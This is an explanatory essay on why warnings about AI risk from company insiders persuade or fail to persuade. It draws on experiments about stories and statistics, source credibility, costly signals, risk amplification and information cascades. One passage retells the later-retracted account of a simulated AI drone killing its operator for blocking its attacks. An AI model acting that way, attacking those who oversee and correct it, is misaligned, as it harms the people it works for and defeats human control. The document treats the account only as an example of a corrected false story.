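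This evidence gives little support to the claim that one person's story reliably moves people to act. Even if the effect were reliable, it would fit AI risk poorly, because an insider who resigns isn't the victim, and a story about extinction has no single identifiable victim like Rokia.

### What is left a day later

Almost all of this research measured people's reactions right after they read the message, so it didn't test whether the effects lasted. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) found that after one day the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs had faded by 73%, while the effect of a story had faded by only 32%, a difference called the story-statistic gap.

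Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) describe their main experiment at length in a working paper, whose figures differ slightly from those in the published article. Participants learned about three imaginary products, such as a restaurant, a bicycle and a video game. Each product had a number of reviews, every one either positive or negative, and any number of positive reviews was equally likely. Participants estimated the chance that a review picked at random would be positive. Before they learned more, the sensible answer was 50%.

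Participants then saw a statistic for one product, for example that 4 out of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another they saw a story, which gave the verdict of one randomly chosen review along with six or seven sentences about the reviewer's experience. In one story, Justin went to a restaurant where the fish looked stale, the sushi fell apart and the waiter was rude. For the third product they saw nothing extra. Participants gave their estimates immediately and again the next day, without seeing the information again. Accurate answers improved their chance of winning $30. The final sample was 985 people.

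The researchers measured how many percentage points each estimate had moved from 50% in the direction the information pointed. On the second day, they also asked people to write down whatever they remembered, and counted how many correctly recalled both the kind of information they had seen and whether it was positive or negative.

| Information | Effect at once (points) | Effect a day later (points) | Correct recall a day later |
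|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 | 5.6 | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 | 12.3 | 61% |

People's first reactions were quite reasonable. A perfect reasoner would have changed their beliefs by 22.0 points on average for the statistics and by 18.7 for the stories, counting a story's verdict as evidence but not its details about the sushi. Participants came close to both figures. Their beliefs became distorted overnight because they forgot the statistics, which were the better evidence, sooner than the stories.

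The same averages can illustrate how people might respond to an insider's claim. Suppose two readers have no idea how many researchers at an AI lab privately expect a catastrophe, so each puts the chance that a randomly chosen researcher does at 50%. One reads a survey in which most of the researchers who answered expect a catastrophe. The other reads about a single researcher who admitted it to a colleague over dinner. If they react like the average participant, the survey reader's estimate rises to 70.6% and the story reader's to 68.3%. The next day, the survey reader's estimate has fallen to 55.6% and the story reader's to 62.3%. Someone who polled them on the first day would find the survey slightly more persuasive, but a day later would find that the story had more than twice the effect.

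If each effect shrinks by a constant proportion every hour, the story's effect would overtake the statistic's after about three hours. Graeber and colleagues measured the effects at only two moments, so the exact time is a guess.

### Why the story lasts longer

Graeber and colleagues explain the gap with a model of memory in which a question acts as a cue. A question about the restaurant may bring the wrong memory to mind. Sometimes a person remembers the exact figure or their own earlier answer. Otherwise, they search their memories of experiences, and memories similar to the one they need interfere with the search. They use the right memory if they retrieve it and go back to 50% if they don't.

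Similarity in the model runs from 0, for memories with nothing in common, to 1, for identical ones. The chance of finding the right memory is 1 divided by the sum of its similarity to itself, which is 1, and its similarity to each of the rival memories:

chance of recall = 1 ÷ (1 + total similarity to rival memories)

Percentages look much alike, so a statistic closely resembles its rivals in memory. A story about stale sushi and a rude waiter has little in common with anything said about a bicycle. To use invented numbers, suppose a statistic has a similarity of 0.4 to each rival and a story has a similarity of 0.1. With two rivals, the chance of recalling the statistic is 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.4), or 56%, and the chance for the story is 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.1), or 83%. With five rivals, the chances fall to 33% and 67%. With no rivals, both are 100%.

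In the experiments, the gap between stories and statistics was close to zero when participants judged only one product. It widened with three products and again with six, because people forgot more of the statistics but recalled the stories about as well as before. A person may therefore remember one important number about one subject well, but is more likely to forget it when it comes with dozens of others.

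The recall figures also support the model. After a day, statistics kept 27% of their original effect, and 27% of participants correctly recalled them. Stories kept 68% of their effect, and 61% of participants recalled them. Among people who had forgotten the information, beliefs returned to roughly 50%, whether they had seen a story or a statistic. Among people who remembered it, stories and statistics had almost the same effect, so the advantage of stories came from more people remembering them.

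Emotion seems to have played a fairly small part. The researchers wrote some stories whose details all matched the verdict, some with mixed details and some with neutral ones. Participants correctly recalled 61%, 55% and 49% of them respectively, and remembered even the neutral stories far better than the statistics. This fits Taylor and Thompson's scepticism about vividness. Distinctive details, even dull ones, may help people remember a case.

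Graeber and colleagues then tested whether a statistic would last longer if it had some detail attached. They asked some participants to imagine and write down a typical review, based on the information they had just seen. The median answer was 22 words long. The exercise gave people no new information and made no real difference to their first estimates. But a day later, the information still moved their estimates by 7.3 points, compared with 5.4 for people who had not done the exercise, and 43% recalled it correctly, compared with 33%. These figures combine people who saw statistics with people who saw a single bare verdict, and the separate results were similar. In the published article, Graeber and colleagues likewise conclude that uninformative detail slows the fading of a statistic, though it closes only part of the gap between a statistic and a real story.

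### When the stories start to resemble each other

Stories lose much of their advantage when they are alike. In another experiment, participants read three stories, about a café, a restaurant and a bar. In one version each story covered a different topic, and in the other all three were about interior design. The positive story about the bar was word for word the same in both. A day later it moved people's estimates by 4.4 points when the other stories covered different topics, but by only 1.3 points when they covered the same one.

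This seems to matter for AI warnings, since so many of them are resignation stories. Someone who has read about several researchers leaving different labs may well mix up who left where and why. But in the experiment, the stories about the café and the restaurant were negative, so a person who confused them with the bar story got the bar wrong, whereas resignation letters mostly support the same conclusion. A reader who can't tell Leike's letter from Sharma's may still remember that people keep leaving and sounding alarmed. Similarity probably makes readers forget the details of each case, such as Leike's complaint about priorities, and leaves them with a general impression that nobody can check.

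Several other features of the experiments should limit how far anyone generalizes from them. The products were imaginary, so nobody already had an opinion about them, as many people now do about AI. About three in ten of the people invited back did not make it into the final sample. The researchers also left out anyone who moved in the wrong direction after seeing a statistic, which may have made the statistics look a little more effective than they were. In a column republished by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the economists write of a stronger effect "in the long run". That is plausible, but the experiments' one-day delay is too short to show it, and polls usually try to pick up changes over months.

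### When a story turns out to be false

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its human operator because the operator kept stopping it from attacking its targets. The story spread around the world. Within days Hamilton said that he had misspoken, that he had been describing a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. Psychologists and economists have studied how much of a story stays with the people who hear it, using less dramatic material.

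In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later correction said the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still blamed the paint and gas for the fire. They did this less when given another cause, such as arson. A correction that gives no other cause leaves the event unexplained, and people tend to fall back on the only explanation they have. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found in 2000 that people who became absorbed in a story about a murder shifted their beliefs to match it, whether the story was labelled fact or fiction.

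Numbers are also hard to unlearn. Goncalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) compared how people respond to a retraction with how they respond to new information that should have the same effect. An earlier version, *Learning versus Unlearning*, found that people adjusted their estimates about a third less after a retraction. They also took longer to respond to retractions, made more mistakes and gave more varied answers. The economists concluded that retractions are harder to think through because people have to work out what they would have believed without the original claim.

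*Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), which shares two authors with the research on the story-statistic gap, compares corrected stories with corrected numbers. In the experiment, 1,500 people estimated what share of analysts rated imaginary companies positively, starting from 50% for each company. They then saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a paragraph of reasons. The researchers told them there was an even chance that the analyst had been talking about a different company. Participants gave an estimate, learned for certain whether the recommendation applied, and gave another estimate.

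When the information did not apply, the right answer was to go back to 50%. People who had seen only a recommendation ended up an average of 1.3 points away from 50%, in the direction of the false information, while people who had also read the reasons ended up 4.2 points away. The researchers call the difference of about 3 points a "qualitative residue". It was 3.5 points when an animated analyst delivered the message on video and 2.4 points in text, but the gap between video and text could easily have been chance.

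The story's remaining effect was hard to eliminate. It was 2.2 points when the correction appeared on the same screen as the question, 4.4 points when people had to confirm that they had read the correction, and 3.1 points when they knew before reading the story that it was about a different company. The last result suggests that the complexity of retractions can't be the whole explanation, because there was nothing to retract. Musolff and colleagues think a story makes people picture a good or bad company, which changes their starting point without their treating it as evidence, and that when people later discard the analyst's opinion, they return to the altered starting point.

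They found some support for this in how people talked. After learning that the story was irrelevant, participants recorded a spoken description of the company, and a program rated how positive or negative their voices sounded. The gap in tone between those who had read a positive recommendation and those who had read a negative one was about twice as large when the recommendation had come with a story. People who had seen a story also said they could picture the company more vividly, and they were slightly more confident in their estimates, though these were less accurate. Most of the story's remaining effect came from people who admitted that it had influenced them, so noticing the influence was not enough to remove it.

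Musolff and colleagues also replaced the persuasive paragraphs with neutral descriptions of the company's offices and products. The residue fell to 0.9 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. They conclude that the residue comes from the persuasive content rather than from detail itself. The evidence for this is limited, because plausible values for neutral stories run up to 2.4 points, the same as the residue for persuasive stories in text.

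In the experiments, "story" and "statistic" are also loose labels. Each statistic was one analyst's opinion rather than a summary of many cases. The stories praised or criticised a management team in general terms and described no events, so they resemble Hubinger's stated opinion about extinction more than the story of the drone that killed its operator. A story that describes an event might have a larger lasting effect, as the researchers suggest when they point out that their stories were short, generic and about invented companies.

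These effects are small compared with that of the correction, which brought people within about 4 points of where they should have been. But participants answered immediately after reading a correction that they could not miss. Outside the laboratory, many people who hear a story never hear the correction, and those who do must remember it. A one-line correction has few distinctive details, so if Graeber and colleagues are right, people should forget it sooner than the story. Musolff and colleagues could not test this because they did not ask participants again the next day.

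## Why an insider is believed

The storytellers in the experiments on stories and statistics were strangers to the participants. Participants knew nothing about Justin except what happened at the restaurant, so they had no reason to trust one reviewer more than another. An insider has a job and a reputation, and has sometimes made a sacrifice, and these facts may persuade people who would ignore the same words from someone else.

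Psychologists separate the effect of a speaker from the effect of a message by attributing the same words to different sources. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, had students read articles on questions such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students thought the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Trusted sources immediately won over a net 23% of readers, and distrusted ones only 7%, although both groups learned the facts equally well. Four weeks later the difference had gone, because some readers of trusted sources had returned to their old opinions and some readers of distrusted ones had adopted the article's view. Hovland and Weiss concluded that people had remembered the content but lost track of who wrote it. In 1953 Hovland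 and Herbert Kelman found that reminding people of the source brought the difference back.

An insider's standing may therefore matter most in the first days after a warning. Coxon's case could be different because the resignation was itself the news, so people who remember the thread are likely to remember that its author had just quit.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

Source credibility is how much an audience believes a message because of who delivers it. Researchers usually divide it into expertise (whether the speaker is in a position to know) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker would honestly say what they know).

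Audiences often judge a speaker's expertise by job title. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced Coxon as a former safety researcher, but Coxon's own thread described three years of pretraining research. Someone in pretraining sees how quickly models improve, but doesn't necessarily work on whether they are dangerous or how to control them. The job title ABC used probably made Coxon sound more expert on the question viewers cared about, and few of them would have known to check.

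Some audiences pay more attention to the speaker than others do. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had people read either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable person. Those who expected to discuss the topic afterward were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, and the writer's likability made no difference. Those who expected to discuss something else responded mainly to likability. Likability differs from credibility, but psychologists have often found the same pattern for expertise. If the pattern holds for AI, the speaker's identity should matter most to people who have given the subject little thought, probably most of the public, while AI researchers should care more about the argument.

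Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, found that a speaker's high credibility could help or hurt persuasion, or make no difference, depending on what the audience already thought. It helped with people who disagreed, because they argued back less. People who already agreed were sometimes more persuaded by a less credible speaker, apparently because they made up for the weak source by thinking of more arguments themselves. A distinguished insider may therefore win over more sceptics than an obscure one, but have little extra effect on people who are already worried.

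### Speaking against one's own interest

In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether a disreputable speaker could become persuasive. Participants read a newspaper interview with a convicted criminal, Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano. In one version he wanted more lenient courts, and readers' opinions shifted slightly the other way. In another he wanted stricter courts, and he was about as persuasive as a respected public official who made the same case. Napolitano knew something about courts in both versions, but he was arguing against his own interest only when he asked for stricter ones.

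Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken used an experiment in 1978 to work out why this happens. Wood (1978) describes it in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting the river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or make gradual changes and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the overhaul. The speech was the same for everyone, but the researchers varied what participants knew about the lawyer and the audience.

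Some participants learned that the lawyer had worked with environmental groups, and others that he had worked with industry. An environmentalist who wants a clean river may sincerely have a one-sided view of the facts, which Eagly and colleagues called a knowledge bias. Participants who were told he had worked with environmental groups thought he was sincere, but they found the speech less persuasive than did those who were told he had worked with industry.

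Other participants learned who the candidate's audience was. A candidate who tells environmentalists and tourist businesses what they want to hear may not believe it, which is a reporting bias. Participants thought this candidate was insincere and found the speech unpersuasive. They found the same speech more persuasive when the audience was company workers, whose jobs the overhaul might threaten.

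In each case the audience looked for a reason the lawyer might have taken that position even if it was wrong. When there wasn't one, they concluded that the facts had led the lawyer there. The social psychologist Harold Kelley had described this reasoning. People discount a cause when they can see another that would explain the same behaviour, and give it more weight when the behaviour happened despite something that should have prevented it.

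Resigning from an AI company addresses only one of the two biases. Someone who has left no longer has to please the company, so listeners have less reason to suspect a reporting bias. But the person who resigned has still spent years among colleagues who talk about superintelligence every day. A sceptic can accept that Coxon is sincere and still think that the labs are full of people who have talked each other into their beliefs. Similarly, participants who thought the environmental lawyer was sincere were still less persuaded.

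Wood also expected that listeners might not believe the facts had led a speaker to a position very far from their own, however little the speaker had to gain. Many people would see a prediction of human extinction within a decade as that far from their own view, and they may find it easier to decide that the speaker is strange than that the danger is real. Wood pointed out that the basic effect had not appeared in every earlier experiment, possibly because few researchers had checked what participants expected the speaker to say.

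### What Coxon gave up

A costly signal is an act that requires enough sacrifice to suggest that the speaker means it. Coxon's sacrifice was financial. Anthropic employees own none of their shares outright until they have worked there for six months, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Axios contrasted this with earlier researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and had presumably kept their stock.

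A costly signal is informative only if a sincere person would send it and an insincere one would not. To use invented numbers, suppose that someone who doesn't believe the warning would value the resulting fame at $200,000, while someone who does believe it would give up as much as $2 million to have warned people. If resigning costs $50,000, both would resign, and the audience can't tell whether the person believes the warning. If it costs $1 million, only the believer would resign, and if it costs $5 million, neither would.

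How strongly Coxon's resignation shows sincerity depends on what the shares were worth, which Axios did not report, and on how much fame Coxon expected. The eventual audience was enormous, but nobody could have counted on that. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post by a software writer, reports that Leike's resignation post from OpenAI got about one twenty-eighth as many views. Someone planning a publicity stunt would have had to expect a far larger audience than a much more senior researcher had drawn.

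Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI. Those shares would probably lose value if governments followed the thread's advice and temporarily banned improvements to models, so the warning goes against Coxon's financial interest too. A reader who thinks that talk of doom is good publicity for AI would conclude instead that Coxon still has something to gain.

Giving up money is harder to fake than seeming to have no stake. A Macmillan psychology textbook describes companies that pay writers to pose as delighted customers in online reviews and add typos to look ordinary. But an employer or a reporter can check when an insider's forfeited shares would have vested.

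### Does the sacrifice do the persuading?

Experiments on whistleblowers are rare. The closest is probably Donald Dutton's 1973 study of the "maverick effect", in which speakers who had abandoned a comfortable career to take a new position seemed more trustworthy and changed more minds than speakers who gave their organisation's official line. In 1975, John Levine and Ronald Valle similarly found that people thought better of a reformed alcoholic who argued against drinking than of a lifelong teetotaller.

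A more recent experiment casts some doubt on the explanation. Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer, helped lead the campaign against genetically modified crops, then announced at a farming conference in 2013 that it had been a mistake. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019), in *Conversion messages and attitude change*, showed 727 American adults one of three videos cut from that speech. Two of the videos lasted about a minute and a half. In one, Lynas listed the benefits of the crops, and in the other he described his old beliefs and said why they were myths. The third, just over three minutes long, also explained that he changed his mind when he noticed that the campaign rejected science that environmentalists accepted on climate change.

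Viewers then rated how credible Lynas was and how strong the arguments were, both on seven-point scales, and gave their own views on the crops. The researchers wanted to know which rating carried the effect of the conversion story. They estimated this by multiplying how much the story raised a rating by how much a one-point rise in that rating went with a more favourable attitude:

- For argument strength, 0.28 × 0.53 gives 0.15.
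- For credibility, even the longer story gives only 0.13 × 0.05, or less than 0.01.

The attitude scale had a typical spread of 0.75, so the effect through argument strength was modest and the effect through credibility was close to zero. The short conversion story worked as well as the long one. The results were much the same when the researchers replaced credibility with a measure of whether viewers thought Lynas had changed position for good reasons. Lyons and colleagues suggest that a surprising change of mind makes people examine the arguments more closely, and that the arguments then seem stronger because the speaker has already answered the objections to them.

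This counts against a simple version of the costly-signal idea, but the experiment may have been a fairly weak test of it. All three videos opened by naming two books Lynas had written about climate change, so every viewer could see an environmentalist defending a technology that many environmentalists oppose. Even among those who saw the plain list of benefits, 54% thought Lynas had changed sides, compared with 92% and 91% for the conversion videos. If every viewer could already see what Lynas stood to lose by speaking out, comparing the videos would miss much of its effect. The measure of argument strength also included questions such as whether the argument made viewers feel confident about the crops. That is close to asking for their attitude again, so the measure was bound to predict attitudes well.

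The comparison with AI is loose in other ways. Lynas moved towards the scientific consensus and reassured people, while Coxon warned them about something on which scientists disagree. Lynas lost allies and suffered embarrassment when he changed his mind, but he gave up no fixed sum of money. Lyons and colleagues thought that a switch from support to opposition might work differently.

If their explanation holds for insiders, though, a resignation mostly gets the warning a closer hearing, and whether it persuades then depends on its argument. Coxon's thread contained more assertion than explanation, and Hubinger's reply gave no account of how AI might kill everyone, so a reader who looked harder at either would have found little to examine.

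### Warnings from people who stay

According to paddo, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Coxon's former employer, Anthropic, responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Amodei also set out how the company would continue developing AI. Hubinger and Marks had already backed the warning while working at Anthropic.

People read warnings like these in two incompatible ways. Some see an admission against interest, like a drug company announcing that its own medicine may be deadly. Such a statement attracts regulators and lawsuits and could put off customers, so the company presumably wouldn't make it without believing it. Others see advertising, on the reasoning that a product that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful, and investors and customers may want to own some of it. Coxon anticipated this second reading in the thread, writing "This is not a marketing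 stunt".

Some people also suspect that large companies want regulation that smaller rivals can't afford. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research group Google Brain, accused big technology companies of this in 2023. Readers argued about it in the comments under Newport's essay on the Coxon affair, and one replied that computing costs already keep most rivals out, so extra rules would change little.

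The researchers told the people in Eagly's experiment what the lawyer's interests were. But an AI company's audience has to decide for itself whether frightening people is good or bad for business, and the answer determines whether it takes a sentence from Amodei as an admission or an advertisement. The same sentence could easily be both, since investors and regulators react to it differently.

If the warnings were mainly advertising, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private, but Coxon reported the opposite. Support for rules that would really cost the company money would also be hard to explain as marketing. Agreement alone is weaker evidence. Amodei agreed with Coxon but changed nothing that Coxon had asked to change, so he gave up fairly little by agreeing. Staff probably also risk little by making similar statements now that their chief executive has made one.

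Newport accepts neither reading. He thinks the companies are acting against their commercial interest, because they could stop work on the riskiest kind of AI agent, which runs for days without supervision and has access to hacking tools, and lose almost none of their expected revenue. He attributes their persistence to a Silicon Valley ideology in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. In Eagly's terms, he is accusing them of knowledge bias, the kind of bias that sincerity doesn't rule out. Newport treats the staff's statements as a sincere confession of recklessness, but still doubts that such agents can become superintelligent on their own.

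### Distrust of the people in charge

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Of all those polled, 45% had no trust at all, 29% had little, 21% had some and 3% had a lot.

The poll did not cover people who leave those companies. The experiments suggest that distrust of the leaders should help a former employee who criticises them, since people who expect executives to protect their own interests will notice someone who seems to have acted against self-interest. Dutton's mavericks gained from this contrast with the official line. But some people may distrust anyone who has worked in the industry, including a former researcher who helped improve the models. A survey with separate questions about executives, current staff and former staff would show which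 reaction is more common.

It isn't clear how much of the distrust came before the warnings. The poll appeared three weeks after Coxon accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, so some respondents may have trusted the leaders less because they believed Coxon. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, about half had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest. Respondents had the least confidence in Facebook. That question was about who should build AI, and people might answer differently about who tells the truth about it.

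Distrust of the companies also makes systematic evidence less convincing, because so much of it comes from them. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is a far larger sample than any employee's experience, but to someone who doesn't trust Anthropic's leaders, it is a company's report on its own product, with an obvious motive for good news. A resigning employee's story doesn't have that problem. This audience can find an anecdote more convincing than a statistic because of who collected the statistic, even if the anecdote is no more vivid or memorable.

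### Insiders who are not alarmed

Some insiders think the warnings are wrong. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called fears that AI would threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous". LeCun shares credit with Hinton for the neural networks behind modern AI, so an ordinary listener has little reason to prefer one over the other based on expertise.

LeCun was at a disadvantage on trustworthiness. People expect a senior employee of a company that builds AI to say that AI is safe, so they learn little from the statement even if it is true, as with the environmental lawyer's speech. To be more credible, an insider who wanted to reassure people would have to give something up, and it is hard to see how. Nobody resigns to protest that their employer worries too much. Staff who think the danger is overstated mostly keep working, which makes no headlines, and outsiders can't tell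 them from colleagues who are frightened but stay quiet to keep their jobs.

People who share the basic fear also disagree with each other. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic sometimes suffers from "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps its staff justify pressing on. Amodei presumably disagrees about how dangerous those rivals are. Their dispute is about what to do about the risk, but someone who knows only that a researcher and a chief executive disagree might think it is about whether the risk is real.

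When experts disagree in public, people tend to conclude that nobody knows the answer. In 2013, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke found that readers of articles that gave both sides of the supposed link between vaccines and autism became less sure that vaccines were safe, although the science was settled. Lyons and colleagues note that the continuing debate over genetically modified crops may have the same effect. Experts on AI really are divided, so uncertainty is reasonable. But an interview with one alarmed insider and one calm one doesn't show how many others agree with each.

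People also judge experts by more than their credentials. In a 2011 study, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed Americans profiles of fictional scientists with equally impressive careers, varying only what each scientist concluded about subjects such as climate change. Participants were much more likely to regard a scientist as a real expert when the conclusion suited their own values. When Coxon resigned, AI risk had not yet divided Americans as sharply as climate change had. If it does, people may see the same resignation as courageous or political depending on their side.

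## How one warning spreads and another does not

An insider's credibility matters only to people who see the warning, and that number varies widely. In Fortune, Lichtenberg compared three resignation posts on X. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew roughly 1 million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, although Lichtenberg thought Leike had said nearly the same thing. An editor verified the article, but Fortune's journalists used generative AI as a research tool for it, so the figures are worth checking.

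### What the view counts show

The figure for Leike has little independent support. paddo gives 6 million, but cites Fortune elsewhere in the same post and may have taken the number from there.

The figure of about a million views for Sharma is probably too low. Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Research Lead Resigns With Public Warning* traces it to Forbes, which counted views only up to the afternoon of the day Sharma resigned. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* puts the total above 7 million. The Deep Dive is a small outlet and gets the year of Leike's resignation wrong, but the count quite plausibly kept rising after the first afternoon. If the higher figure is right, Sharma reached more people than Leike did.

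The view count for Coxon's post is the best documented. Axios reported 115 million views on 9 September, and Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million the following afternoon. The count had reached 169 million by 13 September, according to paddo, and the copy of the post embedded in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026) shows the same number. Nearly nine-tenths of those views therefore came in the first two days.

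Fortune (2026) wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, which can include the same person more than once and do include people who scroll straight past.

The fourth post in this comparison is a viral essay of nearly 5,000 words that Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, published the week Sharma resigned (CNN, 2026). Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, when most people had not noticed that COVID was about to upend their lives. SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* puts the essay's views at more than 72 million.

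| Post | Date | Views | When counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike leaves OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million | Reported in September 2026 |
| Sharma leaves Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million | First afternoon |
| Sharma leaves Anthropic | February 2026 | More than 7 million | Not stated |
| Shumer's essay | February 2026 | More than 72 million | Not stated |
| Coxon leaves Anthropic | September 2026 | 169 million | Five days later |

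Coxon's post had between 24 and 169 times as many views as Sharma's, depending on which count is right, but less than two and a half times as many as Shumer's. Coxon's reach was not unique, so an explanation for it should also explain why Shumer's essay spread widely in the same week that Sharma's letter did not.

The messages also differed in content. Leike complained about one company's priorities. Sharma's letter "does not accuse. It laments", according to The South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026). Coxon accused two companies by name and gave a date by which everyone might be dead. In 2012 Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman analysed nearly 7,000 New York Times articles and found that readers were more likely to email those that provoked anger or anxiety, and less likely to email sad ones. That would favour Coxon over Sharma, but the differences they found were modest,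 far less than twentyfold.

### Stations and ripples

In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and five colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk framework to explain why some accidents that hurt few people have enormous consequences, while hazards that kill many, such as radon gas in homes, attract little concern.

The process starts with an event, which can be an accident or just a report of one. People take the event as a signal of how dangerous something is. Kasperson and colleagues thought a signal had more effect when the information was plentiful, disputed, dramatic or symbolic. The signal then passes through what they called amplification stations, such as scientists, reporters, officials, campaigners and friends. Each station selects and interprets some of the information, then passes on a stronger or weaker version. People's reactions lead to further consequences,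 such as lost sales, lawsuits and new regulations. These spread from the people directly affected to the company, its industry and sometimes unrelated technologies. Three Mile Island is the standard example.

News of Coxon's resignation spread quickly, and some of those who passed it on changed the message. According to sceptics whose findings paddo reports, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that write about AI policy quoted the thread within 15 minutes. Hubinger then added the figure of 10%. Axios turned that figure into an analogy, asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Many people will have encountered the warning only through this analogy, which neither insider supplied.

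X's ranking software, which decides what users see, probably had the largest effect on how far the warnings spread. Lichtenberg reports about 5,000 reposts of Sharma's letter, or one for every 200 views if the lower view count is right. Coxon's post had 164,000 reposts, or one for roughly every 1,000 views. People who saw Coxon's post may have been no more inclined to share it, and X may have shown it to many more of them. This evidence is weak because the proportion of viewers who share a post usually falls as it spreads beyond the author's followers, and because Sharma's repost and view counts may come from different times.

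Stations can also make separate events look like one. Around the time Sharma left, an OpenAI researcher named Hitzig resigned over advertising and user data, and two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI left as well. Media reports called the departures a "wave", although they had little in common, according to V2 Radio's *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?*

Some campaigners pay to reach a larger audience. ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the videos on its YouTube channel had drawn a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million.

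Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman were probably the first researchers to apply the framework to AI, in a 2020 study of Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. They found that people on Twitter began to associate AI with risk, mostly existential risk, mainly from the last quarter of 2014, though Twitter users are a poor sample of the public. No disaster had occurred, and Neri and Cozman concluded that experts' public statements had driven the change. That autumn Musk compared AI research to "summoning the demon", and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. These early amplifiers were famous outsiders, since Hawking did not build AI and Musk did not co-found OpenAI until the following year.

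News coverage later moved in a similar direction. In 2024, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund analysed more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 English-language news articles that mentioned AI, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Coverage rose tenfold, and reporters gave more space to experts and political leaders and linked AI more closely with danger. Hinton left Google near the end of that period, so part of the shift may reflect warnings like his rather than a change in how journalists approached the subject.

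Critics of the framework objected early on that "amplification" implies a true signal that society then distorts. Researchers can estimate deaths from radon and compare them with the level of concern, but they can't do this for extinction by AI. Nobody can therefore say whether the public amplified Coxon's warning beyond what it deserved or muffled Leike's and Sharma's. The framework is also so broad that almost any outcome fits it afterwards, which makes it more useful for listing who passed a message on than for predicting which message will spread.

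Coxon's post quickly had political effects, and it could also have affected Anthropic's finances. Hubinger's reply came weeks before a planned stock market flotation that could value the company at $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people saw the reply as a communications blunder or fear marketing.

### How a crowd can agree on very little evidence

Someone who sees a post with 790,000 likes learns what other people think of it as well as what it says. In 1992, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this can lead sensible people to ignore their own judgement, a process called an information cascade.

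Suppose a warning is equally likely to be true or false, and people judge it one after another. Each has a private clue, such as knowledge of the industry, that is right two times out of three. They can see earlier verdicts but not the clues behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own clue. A clue in favour of the warning doubles the odds that it is true, and a clue against it halves them.

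The first two people each have a clue in favour of the warning, so they endorse it. The third person's clue is against it, but they can infer that the first two had favourable clues, so the odds are 1 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 2, or 2 to 1 that the warning is true. The third person therefore endorses it despite their own clue. The fourth learns nothing from this endorsement, because the third would have endorsed the warning either way. The fourth therefore does the same calculation and endorses the warning too, as does everyone afterwards. A thousand endorsements then contain only as much evidence as the first two, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

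If the first two people had both received unfavourable clues, everyone after them would have dismissed the warning in the same way. If the first two disagree, their clues cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. When the warning is true, both people in a pair endorse it with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both dismiss it with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. A true warning is therefore generally endorsed four times out of five and generally dismissed one time out of five. The figures are reversed for a false warning.

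A cascade can spread true or false claims, and it can also bury true ones. In this example, an endorsed warning is more likely to be true than false, but a larger crowd adds no evidence beyond the opinions of the first two people. Lichtenberg points out that Coxon's greater reach doesn't make the claim more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's.

Hubinger and Marks reported beliefs they already held, so they were not copying Coxon in this sense. But they worked at the same company as Coxon and probably had much of the same evidence. If two endorsements rest on a single shared clue, the odds are only 2 to 1, even though the audience sees two people agreeing.

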